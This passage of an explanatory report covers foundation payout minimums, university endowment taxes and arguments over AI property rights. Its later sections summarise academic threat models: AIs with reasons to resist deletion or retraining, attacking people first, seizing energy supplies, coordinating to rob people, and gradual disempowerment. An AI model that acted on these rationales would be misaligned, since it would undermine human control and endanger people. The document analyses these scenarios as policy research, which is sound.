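Distributing 5% a year has limited foundations' growth much more in some periods than in others. In Binfarè and Zimmerschied's data, foundations earned an average of 11.44% a year from 1991 to 2007, weighted by size, so one that distributed 5% still grew by more than 6% a year. From 2008 to 2016 they earned 5.04%, so the same payout would have almost stopped their growth, even before inflation.

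Over the whole period the return was 9.18% a year. At that rate, a foundation that started with $100 million, distributed 5% of its assets every year and received no gifts would have ended with about $290 million, or about $160 million after inflation. But American household wealth roughly quadrupled over the same 26 years, so the foundation's share of it would have fallen by more than a quarter. If it had distributed 1.7% a year, it would have ended with about $650 million and a larger share than it started with.

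Steuerle worked out the general condition in 1976. Foundations' share of national wealth rises only if

r + c > a + w

Here r is the foundations' return, c is new gifts as a fraction of their assets, a is the payout rate and w is the growth rate of national wealth. With a return of 9.18%, a payout of 5% and national wealth growing at about 5.5%, foundations as a group would need new gifts worth about 1.3% of their assets each year to keep their share of national wealth. So if enough rich people keep creating new foundations, a payout floor can shrink the share of every existing foundation while the group's share rises.

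The 5% minimum also changes how foundations invest. When interest rates fall, a foundation that wants to keep its capital intact can't cut its spending below 5%, so it has a reason to look for higher returns. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations moved into riskier assets as rates fell, especially those already spending close to the minimum. Large foundations moved toward investments such as private equity and hedge funds, and small ones toward ordinary shares.

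### Complying without spending on charity

The largest gap in the rule is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but recommends who should receive it, and federal law sets no minimum payout for the account. A foundation's grant to such a fund counts in full toward its required payout, because the recipient is legally a public charity.

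A foundation with $100 million could therefore put $4.86 million a year into a donor-advised fund that invested the money and granted nothing. The foundation would meet its minimum, and the two pools together would grow almost as fast as if nobody had spent anything. The IRS asks a foundation with advisory rights over the fund to explain how the money will serve a charitable purpose, but the technique is routine. *Key Tax and Compliance Considerations for Private Foundation Year End Readiness* (2026), by the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, suggests it as a way to meet the minimum.

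Foundations seem to have given little to donor-advised funds so far. Binfarè and Zimmerschied counted nearly $3 billion in such grants from 2010 to 2020. That was about 0.4% of all the money foundations distributed, assuming they distributed as much every year as they did in 2016. The share going to these funds rose in years when a foundation's investments did well, which suggests that some foundations used the funds to store money they had to distribute but were not ready to spend. Binfarè and Zimmerschied also think some foundations used the funds for personal benefit.

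Administrative costs probably take more of the required spending away from charities, though not all of this is waste, since somebody has to read the applications and check the results. If the foundation in the example spent $600,000 on staff, rent and travel for its grantmaking, charities would receive about $4.26 million instead of $4.86 million. The cost of overseeing investments does not count toward the minimum, according to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns*. But many employees do both kinds of work, and the IRS accepts any reasonable method of dividing their pay, as long as the foundation uses it consistently. In 1984 Congress limited the grantmaking costs that could count, but that limit is no longer in the statute.

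### Canada's disbursement quota

Canada has a similar rule, the disbursement quota, which covers charities generally and not only private foundations. Until 2023, a charity had to spend at least 3.5% a year of the property it did not use for its own work. For fiscal years starting in 2023 or later, Parliament kept that rate for the first $1 million and raised it to 5% for anything above that, as Carters' *CRA Publishes Rules Regarding Disbursement Quota* (2023) reports. The minimum for a foundation with 100 million Canadian dollars therefore rose from $3.5 million to $4,985,000.

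Canada is now stricter than the United States in at least two ways. Spending on a charity's administration and management does not count toward the quota, according to CCCC's *Disbursement Quota Changes in Effect*. If the foundation in the earlier example were Canadian, it would have to spend about 17% more on charity, not counting administration. Charities can also no longer exclude savings for a future project from the calculation, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Accumulation of property*, although earlier approvals remain valid until they expire. The agency can still reduce a particular charity's quota.

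Canada bases its minimum on the average value of a charity's property over the 24 months before the year begins (Canada Revenue Agency, *Disbursement quota calculation*). This partly addresses a problem that Steuerle had pointed out in the American rule. Share prices usually fall around the start of a recession, so the minimum falls just when charities most need help. He proposed setting each year's minimum at a weighted average of the previous year's minimum and 5% of current assets. If assets fell from $100 million to $70 million, the ordinary minimum would fall from $5 million to $3.5 million, but with two thirds of the weight on the previous year's minimum, it would fall only to $4.5 million.

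### Should the floor be higher?

Defenders of the current 5% minimum want foundations to be able to last forever. Foundation managers told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*, in *What's So Special About 5*, that they had a duty to protect their endowments for future generations. Even 5% may be too much for some foundations. Binfarè and Zimmerschied stress that to last, a foundation has to spend less than its average return, because money grows more slowly than that average when returns vary.

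A much higher minimum spending rate would use up most of a foundation's money within a few decades. The Philanthropy Roundtable, which opposes higher minimums, describes a simulation in *What Higher Foundation Payout Rules Would Mean for Charities*. After thirty years, foundations under a 12% rule could make only about a fifth as many grants as under the 5% rule. A simpler calculation, for a foundation that starts with $100 million, earns a steady 7% and receives no gifts, gives a somewhat smaller drop.

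| | 5% payout | 12% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in the first year | $5 million | $12 million |
| Total grants over thirty years | $203 million | $188 million |
| Money left after thirty years | $181 million | $21 million |
| Grants in the following year | $9.1 million | $2.6 million |

Charities would receive more each year under the 12% rule for about the first twelve years, and less after that. Discounted at 7% a year, all the grants the foundation will ever make are worth $100 million today under either rule. The 12% rule is therefore better if spending on charity now does more good than investing at 7% and spending later, as it might for a vaccine that stops an epidemic early.

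Supporters of a higher minimum also point to the current finances of charities. Candid describes foundations whose assets are rising while many of the nonprofits they support are in financial distress. It also describes Level Up, a pledge campaign that asks foundations to voluntarily spend more than 5%. Supporters can also argue that taxpayers helped pay for the endowments through the original deductions, and so have a claim to see results within their lifetimes.

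A higher minimum spending rate need not reduce charitable giving in the long run if donors keep setting up new foundations. In 1975, a private commission on philanthropy recommended the flat 5% rate that Congress adopted a year later. Some commission members dissented, arguing that it was not necessarily bad for a foundation to slowly spend all its assets and close, as long as others were being created.

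## What have taxes on investment income done to university endowments?

The federal tax on university endowments has been too small to slow their growth much. Under a 2017 law, a few dozen rich private universities paid 1.4% of their investment income, or roughly 0.1% of their assets, a year. In 2025 Congress raised the top rate to 8%. The higher rates began only in July 2026 for universities whose fiscal year starts that month, so most claims about their effects are still forecasts.

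### How an endowment spends

An endowment is a pool of gifts that a university invests and spends from each year. Donors usually require the university to keep the original gift intact, and they often specify what the income must pay for, such as scholarships or a professor's salary. Tait (2026) reports in *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* that only about a quarter of Yale's endowment income and a fifth of Harvard's is free of these restrictions. The restrictions can last forever because the rule against perpetuities does not apply to charitable gifts. A university needs a court's permission to change them.

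About three quarters of institutions spend a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over several years, typically three. If an endowment is worth $1 billion, then $1.1 billion, then $1.2 billion, a 5% rule allows spending of $55 million, which is only 4.6% of the latest value. Averaging protects budgets when markets fall, but it also means a growing endowment spends less than its stated rate.

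In the NACUBO-Commonfund survey of 657 institutions for the year to June 2025, the average spending rate was 4.9%, and the average return over the previous ten years was 7.7% a year. Without gifts, an endowment with those averages would grow by 2.8% a year. But gifts replace much of what universities spend. According to Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*, spending exceeded gifts and other additions by an average of 2.2% of an endowment's value. At that rate, an endowment with a 7.7% return would grow by about 5.5% a year, roughly as fast as American household wealth grew from 1991 to 2016.

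### Why universities save at all

The law professor Henry Hansmann pointed out in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) that it is not obvious why universities accumulate endowments. Large companies borrow, and so do private universities in Japan, while rich American universities own their buildings outright and also hold a fortune in securities. Hansmann observed that every dollar they add to it is a dollar not spent on current students and research.

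The usual justification is fairness between generations. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the economist James Tobin called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". On this view, they should have a discount rate of zero and spend only what the endowment can sustain forever. Yale followed a version of this rule. It estimated its long-run return after inflation at 4.5%, and each year it spent 70% of the previous year's spending plus 30% of 4.5% of the endowment's current value.

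Hansmann objected that future students will probably be richer than today's, so it would be fairer to spend more now. Saving could still do more good in total if investments grow much faster than incomes. Over the previous sixty years, endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation, while income per person had grown by about 2%. At those rates, a dollar saved for fifty years becomes about seven dollars, but it goes to a student with 2.7 times the income. Whether saving does more good depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. When γ is 2, a dollar is worth a seventh as much to the richer student, so saving does no more good than spending now. The case for spending now is stronger if γ is higher or if the university expects future gifts.

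He found other reasons more persuasive. An endowment can support a university through a bad decade, protect its reputation and help it resist outside pressure. The economist Caroline Hoxby later went further in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*. In her model, a university tries to add as much as it can to society's knowledge, and some universities need an endowment to do that.

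But Hansmann also suspected that some trustees want a large endowment for its own sake. Many come from business and are used to measuring success in dollars, and it is easier to see whether a fund has grown than whether students have learned more. They may also expect blame if the university runs short of money, and little credit if its teaching improves. A university has no shareholders who could demand the money, and donors have little control either. If a donor insists that a gift be spent at once, the university can spend it and save other money instead.

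Unlike an AI that owns capital, a university has students and professors who ask it to spend more. Despite those demands, Yale's endowment grew about twelvefold after inflation between 1920 and 1985, with the help of gifts, although it lost 43% of its purchasing power between 1969 and 1979.

Hansmann thought it was too early to restrict endowments, partly because the money is at least invested productively. But he said less favorable tax treatment might be appropriate if universities tend to accumulate too much, which HistPhil (2025) calls somewhat prescient.

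### The 2017 and 2025 taxes

The 2017 tax applied to private universities with at least 500 tuition-paying students and more than $500,000 in investments per student. The rate was 1.4% of net investment income, which is interest, dividends, rents and realized gains, minus the cost of earning them. The tax raised about $380 million from 56 universities in 2023, according to *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments* (Baum, 2025).

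The 2025 law raised the minimum to 3,000 tuition-paying students, which exempts many small colleges with large endowments. The rates now depend on the endowment per student, under the Internal Revenue Code's *Excise tax based on investment income of private colleges and universities*:

| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| Under $500,000 | None |
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
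| Over $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
| Over $2 million | 8% |

These rates apply to tax years that begin after December 31, 2025. Each applies to all of a university's investment income, not just the part above a threshold. Suppose a university has 10,000 students, a $20 billion endowment and a 7.7% return. At exactly $2 million per student, it owes about $62 million a year. One more dollar in the endowment would raise the bill to about $123 million, unless the university also enrolled one more student.

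Harvard expects the new endowment tax to cost it about $300 million a year (Clifton 2026, *Trump’s New Endowment Tax Is Already Reshaping Higher Education*). Its endowment exceeds $50 billion, so the tax would take a little under 0.6% of its assets annually. Clifton puts Harvard in the 4% bracket, but the 8% rate fits the $300 million figure better. At 4%, a bill that size would require $7.5 billion of taxable income, or about 15% of the endowment.

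An endowment that earned 7.7% a year and spent 4.9% of its value would roughly quadruple in fifty years without the tax. If it paid 8% of its income in tax and still spent 4.9%, it would roughly triple. The tax would equal about 0.6% of the endowment each year, but a much larger share of the university's budget. Princeton's endowment was about 12 times its annual budget in a 2019 analysis that Baum cites, so the tax would equal about 7% of that budget.

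Forecasts of the revenue disagree widely. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the change to raise an additional $761 million through 2034, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2025). Yale alone expected to owe $280 million for 2026, the firm reports. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, forecast that 20 universities would pay $1.7 billion in 2026 and $2.5 billion by 2030, according to The Washington Times (2025). Even after subtracting what the old tax raised, the think tank's first-year figure is higher than the committee's figure for the whole period. The committee had to allow for the small colleges that stopped paying, and it may have expected more avoidance, but Yale's forecast suggests that the committee's estimate is too low.

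### What universities have done so far

President Trump signed the new law on July 4, 2025, but endowment spending had risen before the law could have affected it. In the fiscal year that ended that June, institutions in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey withdrew $33.4 billion, nearly 11% more than the year before. Endowments paid for an average of 15.2% of operating budgets that year, up from 10.9% two years earlier, according to Chief Investment Officer's *In ‘Turbulent Year,’ University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return*.

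Several universities have since cut their budgets and named the tax as one of the reasons. Higher Ed Dive's *Penn undergoes another round of budget-tightening measures* reports that the University of Pennsylvania asked its schools to cut certain spending by 4% for the next fiscal year. Besides the tax, Penn cited new limits on student loans and rising legal, insurance and benefit costs. The tax alone did not force Penn to make these cuts. The American Enterprise Institute forecast that Penn would owe $58.5 million, about 0.24% of its $24.8 billion endowment and 7% of the $857 million operating surplus it had just reported.

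Universities that do not owe the tax have made cuts too. The University of Maryland, a public institution, laid off 84 employees because of lower state and federal funding and higher energy costs, according to Higher Ed Dive's *University of Maryland lays off 84 employees amid budget pressures*. To measure the tax's effect, researchers would have to compare universities just above and below its thresholds, but the first full fiscal year under the new rates does not end until June 2027.

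The Association of American Universities calls the levy a "scholarship tax" and says it will inevitably reduce student aid. Aid receives the largest share of endowment spending, about 47% in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey, but a university could protect it by cutting something else or letting its endowment grow more slowly. Baum thinks universities may also ask donors for more money, because they now need a larger endowment to produce the same income after tax.

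Universities may also look for ways to avoid the tax. Steuerle, Baum and Manny predicted this in *The OBBBA Higher Education Endowment Tax Could Divert Colleges*, when the House was proposing rates of up to 21%. A university could move money into assets that pay no immediate income, use some of its endowment to repay debt, or separate its hospital's endowment from its own. The final law requires the Treasury to write rules against restructuring endowments to escape the tax, according to EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies provisions affecting tax-exempt entities* (2025).

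### The tax on foundations

Private foundations have paid a tax on investment income since 1969. Congress first set it at 4% and said it would cover the cost of supervising foundations, although the money goes into the general budget. The rate is now a flat 1.39%. In 2025 the House voted to keep that rate only for foundations with less than $50 million in assets. Larger ones would have paid 2.78%, 5% or 10%, with the top rate starting at $5 billion. The Senate removed the increase, and the final law kept the flat rate.

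The increase might not have slowed the largest foundations' growth, because a foundation subtracts this tax from the amount it must distribute. A foundation with $5 billion in investments and $250 million of taxable income owes about $3.5 million in tax at 1.39% and must distribute about $243 million. At 10%, it would owe $25 million and have to distribute only about $221 million. If it always gave the legal minimum, the extra tax would come entirely out of its giving to charities, and the foundation would keep as much as before.

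### Taxing income or requiring spending

A tax on investment income sends part of that income to the government and lets the owner save the rest. A payout floor limits how much the owner can save by requiring it to spend a minimum amount on its cause. The table compares the two policies over one year for a $10 billion endowment that earns 7.7%.

| | To the government | To the university's work | Reinvested |
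|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 4.9%, no tax | $0 | $490 million | $280 million |
| 8% tax, spending unchanged | $62 million | $490 million | $218 million |
| 8% tax, paid by cutting spending | $62 million | $428 million | $280 million |
| 6% payout floor, no tax | $0 | $600 million | $170 million |

Reformers have proposed a minimum payout for universities several times. In the 1970s, the private commission that recommended the flat 5% rate for foundations wanted a similar rule for all endowed nonprofits, as Hansmann recounts. Germany had a stricter rule, which required endowed institutions to spend all their investment income except capital gains. In about 1985, it began to let them add up to a quarter of their investment income to capital. Senator Charles Grassley later supported a 5% minimum for American universities.

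That floor would change little for the average institution, which already spends 4.9% of its endowment. It might matter more for the largest ones. Together, the institutions in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey withdrew about 3.8% of what they had held a year earlier, which suggests that large endowments spend at a lower rate than the average. Baum doubts a floor would work, because a university could spend 5% of its endowment on salaries and move the tuition money that used to pay them into a new reserve.

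Rules about what the money must pay for have a similar weakness. In 2016 Representative Tom Reed proposed that universities with more than $1 billion spend a quarter of their endowment earnings on student grants or face a tax of 30%, which could rise to 100%. Baum gives the example of a college with 2,000 students and $80 million of investment income that charges each student $20,000 and gives an average of $4,000 in aid. If it raises both the charge and the average aid by $2,000, aid rises from 10% to 15% of its investment income, but the average student pays the same.

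For AI owners, the choice between a tax and a payout floor matters most when returns are high. Suppose again that AI owners reinvest 95% of their income and people reinvest 60% of theirs. At a 5% return, an 8% tax on AI owners alone would delay the date when they hold half of all wealth from year 263 to year 335, assuming the government spent the money. A tax of about 37% would keep AI owners' wealth from growing faster than people's, and it would work just as well at a 50% return, which a 5% payout floor would not. But unlike the endowment tax, it would have to cover gains on unsold assets, because an AI owner with few expenses might never need to sell anything.

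## Should AI systems be allowed to own property at all?

The best-developed argument for letting AI systems own property is that it would make people safer. An AI that can earn and keep money has something to lose, so it has a reason to obey the law and to trade with people instead of fighting them. This applies even if nobody thinks the AI deserves property. But the argument is strongest while people have things that AIs want to buy, and AI owners that reinvest nearly everything could eventually own most of those things themselves.

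### A reason to strike first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, make this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They consider AIs that can plan, are roughly as capable as people or somewhat more so, and have goals that partly conflict with people's. Today a company owns any such system and may delete or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more to it than one that shares 40%. But either step would stop the AI from achieving its own goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, and the police and the courts would side with the company.

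Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between AIs and people. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable it permanently.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, but the result depends only on their order.

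The threat of punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear, but a right not to be deleted might. Suppose people can still put an AI with this right to work for them, and that if it obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

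This peace is fragile. If a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so no version of the property right would work. The AI would also doubt the promise, since people lose something with every concession and could later withdraw it.

### How the right to trade changes the game

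Salib and Goldstein would give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make enforceable contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who harms them or steals from them. An AI gains nothing from a contract if its developer can take the proceeds. If people were free to destroy an AI for refusing their offers, those offers would be closer to threats.

Salib and Goldstein rely on small, ordinary deals rather than a contract not to attack, which no court would be left to enforce after a successful attack. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a contract, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. Neither side trusts the other, so they don't trade and get 1 each. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides prefer to keep their word.

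A surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000, but it can succeed only once. Trade gains each side 3 per deal and can go on, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than 5,000 and still has a partner. If both expect trade to continue, both do better by keeping the peace. Attacking is still the best response to an expected attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights early, while AIs are weak, would help convince later AIs that people mean to cooperate.

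The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed, but this is true only up to a point. If a trader values each deal 1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 300, which doesn't make up for 5,000. Trade is the better choice in this model only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that allows a discount rate of about 20% a year. With one deal a year, hardly any owner would be patient enough. A fear that trade will soon end has the same effect as impatience. So the patience that would let AI owners become richer than people might also make them more willing to keep trading with people, as long as people had something to sell.

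There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group could still produce things that others wanted.

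Salib and Goldstein don't expect the rights to matter for every AI. People can control a weak system anyway, and a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself would not need to bargain.

### When nobody needs human labor

Salib and Goldstein concede that if people had nothing to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing what people own. Trade in existing assets would only postpone this. AIs might buy land or power stations that they could use better than people could, and they would have a reason to avoid war because it would destroy some of what they hoped to buy. But once they had bought what they wanted, only human labor would give them a reason to keep trading. Dilution is therefore a direct problem for the argument, because the more AI owners save and buy, the less people have left to sell them.

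They base their hope for human labor on comparative advantage. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Similarly, an AI that cared most about finding prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, to free its scarce chips for finding primes.

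Owning property gives an AI a reason to trade with people only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy limits the AI, it gets more out of each unit by doing a job itself than by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let people starve.

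Comparative advantage doesn't keep wages above any particular level. If an AI could do an hour of human work for 50 cents, including what its chips could otherwise have earned in that time, it would not pay a person more than 50 cents for that work. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised this problem with Salib in episode 44 and added that explaining a job to a person might cost an AI more than the job was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen, and that an oversupply of workers could push wages down to almost zero.

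Both sides also have to believe that trade will last. If they foresee a date after which people will have nothing to sell, they can expect a war then, and each side has a reason to start it sooner. Salib accepts this reasoning if the date is near. He proposes using the years when trade is still worthwhile to shape what comes afterward, for instance by letting AIs keep their rights only if they accept rules that slow further progress in AI. Under full automation, trade would probably only delay war, unless chips stay scarce while energy is plentiful.

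### Would AI owners defend everyone's property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property even if they didn't need human labor. He says property is safe because everyone expects it to be. An owner that helps rob one group weakens that expectation and may be robbed next. Even if it isn't, it will find less to buy, because others stop working and investing.

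Assadi expects AI owners to protect even people who live entirely on capital income, because taking their wealth would undermine trust in property everywhere. He thinks this is also the main reason the other 49 American states don't change the Constitution and take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, even though Alaska could not stop them by force.

Assadi names three situations in which this would fail. A single AI might become so powerful that no other owner mattered. AIs might coordinate so well that they could rob people without endangering one another. Or they might settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. He puts the chance that AI software will improve itself explosively at 5% to 10%. Otherwise he expects AIs to join the economy gradually and work alongside people in mixed organizations, with no obvious line between the two sides. He thinks denying AIs rights would create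 such a line.

Two historical cases offer some support for his argument. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business in Portugal, because they couldn't collect debts from someone in prison. Assadi argues that the removal of the Cherokees from their land harmed the United States too, because other tribes had less reason to trust its offers.

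But white Americans' property stayed secure after that removal. When Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, other English owners kept theirs, and some of them bought what he had taken. A group that is easy to tell apart from other owners can lose everything without much danger to the rest. People living on old wealth in an economy run by machines could be such a group.

Even if Assadi is right, his argument is only about theft. AI owners that respected everyone's property rights could still reduce people's share of capital by saving more than people do.

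Assadi also argues that paying AIs would give companies a stronger reason to align them, or make them want what people want. If an AI owned its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that chose to repay them. But if the AI handed over everything it earned, the company would in practice still get the profits, and the AI would own little. An AI that repaid its debt and kept the rest might not be aligned with anyone in any other respect. Each company would also be training its AIs to be loyal to the company, which might do little for anyone else.

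Some companies might stop building AIs they couldn't own. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI could owe its creator perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had made a hundred times their money. An AI that cost $1 billion to create would need $500 billion of revenue to pay off this debt at 20%. The payments would slow its accumulation of capital, and many AIs would probably never finish paying.

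### What AIs might deserve

Other arguments start from what AIs deserve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2021 that some digital minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. If the goal is to maximize total well-being, such minds should have nearly everything. They consider a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. Total well-being would be almost as high as possible, and people could still be far richer than today because the economy would be so much larger. But if AIs' wealth kept growing faster than people's by the same margin, people's share would fall below 0.01% unless somebody protected it.

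Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the institute Epoch, also favors economic rights for AIs. He accepts that people's share of wealth would fall, and does not object as long as it falls peacefully. People could still become far richer, as in the earlier examples. A smaller share is easy to accept if all that matters is how well people live, but much harder if a share of wealth also brings a share of power.

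Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject the moral claim itself. They argue that an AI could have a natural right to personhood only if it had a unified, lasting consciousness, with good and bad experiences. They think the way today's neural networks are built makes them unlikely to be conscious. They also argue that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially now that leading systems increasingly resemble swarms. Salib and Goldstein doubt that anyone can settle such questions soon, which is one reason they base their case on safety.

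An AI could have a right to decent treatment without having a right to own capital. Hoel and Aguirre distinguish powers, such as holding property, from protections, such as freedom from torture. The law protects a dog from cruelty but does not entitle it to the surplus in a pet trust. An AI that could suffer might have a strong claim to the computing it needs to keep running, but a much weaker claim to compound its savings for centuries. Its claim to wages would be stronger if it had done work it would rather not have done.

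### Companies with no people in them

Hoel and Aguirre also worry about AIs getting rights the way companies do, for practical convenience, regardless of whether they are conscious. They trace this idea to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote around 1250 that a monastery could have certain rights, but not the same kind as a person's, because it had no soul. They argue that almost any right for AIs, including the right to form machine-only corporations, would lead step by step to a "rights monster" that disempowers people.

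A corporation with no human members could set up further companies, hire lawyers to argue for more rights, and back politicians who favored them. American corporations started with basic rights such as owning property and suing, and courts later gave them constitutional protections. Since 2010 these have included a right to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising, as long as the corporations don't coordinate it with a candidate.

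Salib and Goldstein think property rights can exist without political rights. Non-citizens in the United States can own property and enforce contracts but can't vote in federal elections, and foreign companies operating abroad have no right to free speech under American law. Few governments tax either group so heavily that its property rights become worthless.

Salib and Goldstein compare AIs to companies, but an ordinary company has shareholders, so people ultimately own its wealth. An AI with the same rights, and with no one else entitled to what remains after its debts are paid, would be a new kind of owner, so long experience with companies is a poor guide to what it would do.

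Hoel and Aguirre say Delaware's proposed company would in practice give an AI the rights of a corporation. That overstates the June draft, which makes the member the residual claimant. Their warning fits the Argentine bill better, which would allow a company without human shareholders. They recommend that people control all AI systems and that the law require every AI to be registered and to make decisions in a form a court can read. Real human control would rule out AI owners, which goes further than most state laws against AI personhood.

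Salib and Goldstein object that a ban on AI ownership would leave a capable AI with nothing to lose. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can keep control of such a system. If people can, they have little need to offer it property rights in exchange for cooperation, but if they can't, a ban may not accomplish much.

### What people lose with their share

Shares in a company carry votes as well as dividends. If AI owners voted all their shares and people voted only 70% of theirs, AI owners would cast a majority of the votes in a typical company once they owned about 41% of it. They could then choose the board, which decides whether the company hires people and whether it pays dividends, even though people would still own more than half of the company. At a 5% return, this would happen about 20 years before AI owners held half of all wealth.

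A smaller share of wealth also weakens people's bargaining position. Workers with savings can turn down a bad offer, and a town that owns its land can refuse to sell. People with little wealth and no valuable labor can do neither for long. They would also have less to spend on lobbying, lawyers and newspapers than the owners on the other side.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, carries this argument further and claims that people could lose control without any AI attacking them. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, work and fight, and a company needs workers and customers. A government that got most of its revenue from machines would have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied, as is true of governments that live on oil revenue. Owners could also use their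 economic power to change public opinion and laws, and the new laws would then increase their economic power.

Households that own almost no stock can still vote for higher taxes on those that own a lot, so people's share of wealth could fall without an equal fall in their political power. But poor people often won the vote when governments or employers needed their cooperation. Nobody knows how well democracy would survive if governments and employers no longer needed people's cooperation.

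### Would AI owners end up owning nearly everything?

The obvious objection to AI property rights is that AI systems that save more than people could dilute people's share of wealth. Salib and Goldstein say relatively little about the distribution of wealth. They mostly treat AI wealth as a military danger, because a rich AI could buy weapons or make itself more capable until it no longer needed people. Their replies to that danger would still limit dilution to some extent.

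One reply is that people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AIs, even if the AIs were better at everything. Another is that an AI with money can be fined, whereas one that owns nothing can only be switched off. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs that own property to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also require these AIs to disclose what they use their computing power for. Fines would have to be much larger than the harm done so far, because an AI that had secretly gained power might not have harmed anyone yet.

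These duties might keep AI owners from using their wealth to control governments, but an AI could obey all of them and still reinvest 95% of its income. A heavy tax would limit that accumulation, though Salib and Goldstein warn that an extortionate tax would destroy the gains from trade that keep the peace.

Dilution could give people a reason to start the war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each side could then expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer peace only if it left each with more than that. With the saving rates used earlier and a 5% return, AI owners would hold more than 60% of all resources after about 286 years. People would then hold less than 40% and could expect to gain by fighting.

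By then the odds would probably have changed. If each side's chance of winning equaled its share of wealth, neither could expect to gain by fighting. People with 10% of all wealth would have a 10% chance of winning 80%, which is worth 8%, less than they already had. But people who saw this coming might prefer to fight early, while they were still strong. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade remove this temptation, because both sides would be giving up a growing income. That is plausible if people care mainly about how much they have, but less so if they care about their share, or about what the other side could do to them with its wealth.

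### Does a ban only move the wealth to other people?

If AIs could not own property, people would own everything, but a few of them might own nearly all of it. If the people who own the most capable AIs saved as much as the AIs in the earlier examples, their share would grow just as fast. It would make little difference to a family with no capital whether that share belonged to a machine or to a stranger's trust.

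Allowing AI systems to own property could make some difference. Human owners have heirs who may spend the money, and some owners would pay extra for human work. Human owners also need a government that protects human life, which an AI owner might not need.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen even when people own every machine. A government could come to depend on tax from a few AI companies that let AI systems make all their decisions. A ban on AI systems owning property would not prevent this, but it would leave people with a legal right to the money and a clearer basis for taxing or reclaiming it, which would help if courts still enforced that right.

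There are also options between full ownership and none. For Salib and Goldstein's argument to hold, an AI must be able to keep its earnings long enough to use them. An AI that searched for prime numbers, for example, could spend each year's pay on computing, own almost nothing at the end of the year, and still have a reason to trade the next year. The safety argument is therefore much stronger for letting AIs earn and spend than for letting them save without limit.

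## How could wealth held by AI be capped, taxed or redirected?

A government could keep the wealth of AI systems from growing faster than people's by taking about 35% of the systems' income each year, whatever the return on capital. It could take less if people, or a public fund acting for them, saved some of the tax revenue. Many of the taxes that economists propose for an economy run by AI would barely slow the growth of AI-owned wealth, because they fall on consumption or AI services and don't tax reinvested profits.

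Some of the designs below come from proposals about AI. Others come from laws written for different owners, such as foundations and leaseholders.

| Design | What it limits | Who gets the proceeds | Cost in growth | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth levy | Assets | The public | Less reinvestment | Proposed for AI owners |
| Tax on retained income | Income that an owner saves | The public | Less reinvestment | An American tax on companies |
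| Payout floor | Saving | Whomever the AI owner pays | Less reinvestment | Foundation law; proposed for rich people |
| Consumption tax | Spending | The public | Little or none | Proposed for the early years of automation |
| Public fund | Nothing by itself | The public, over time | None if it reinvests | Proposed for shares in AI companies |
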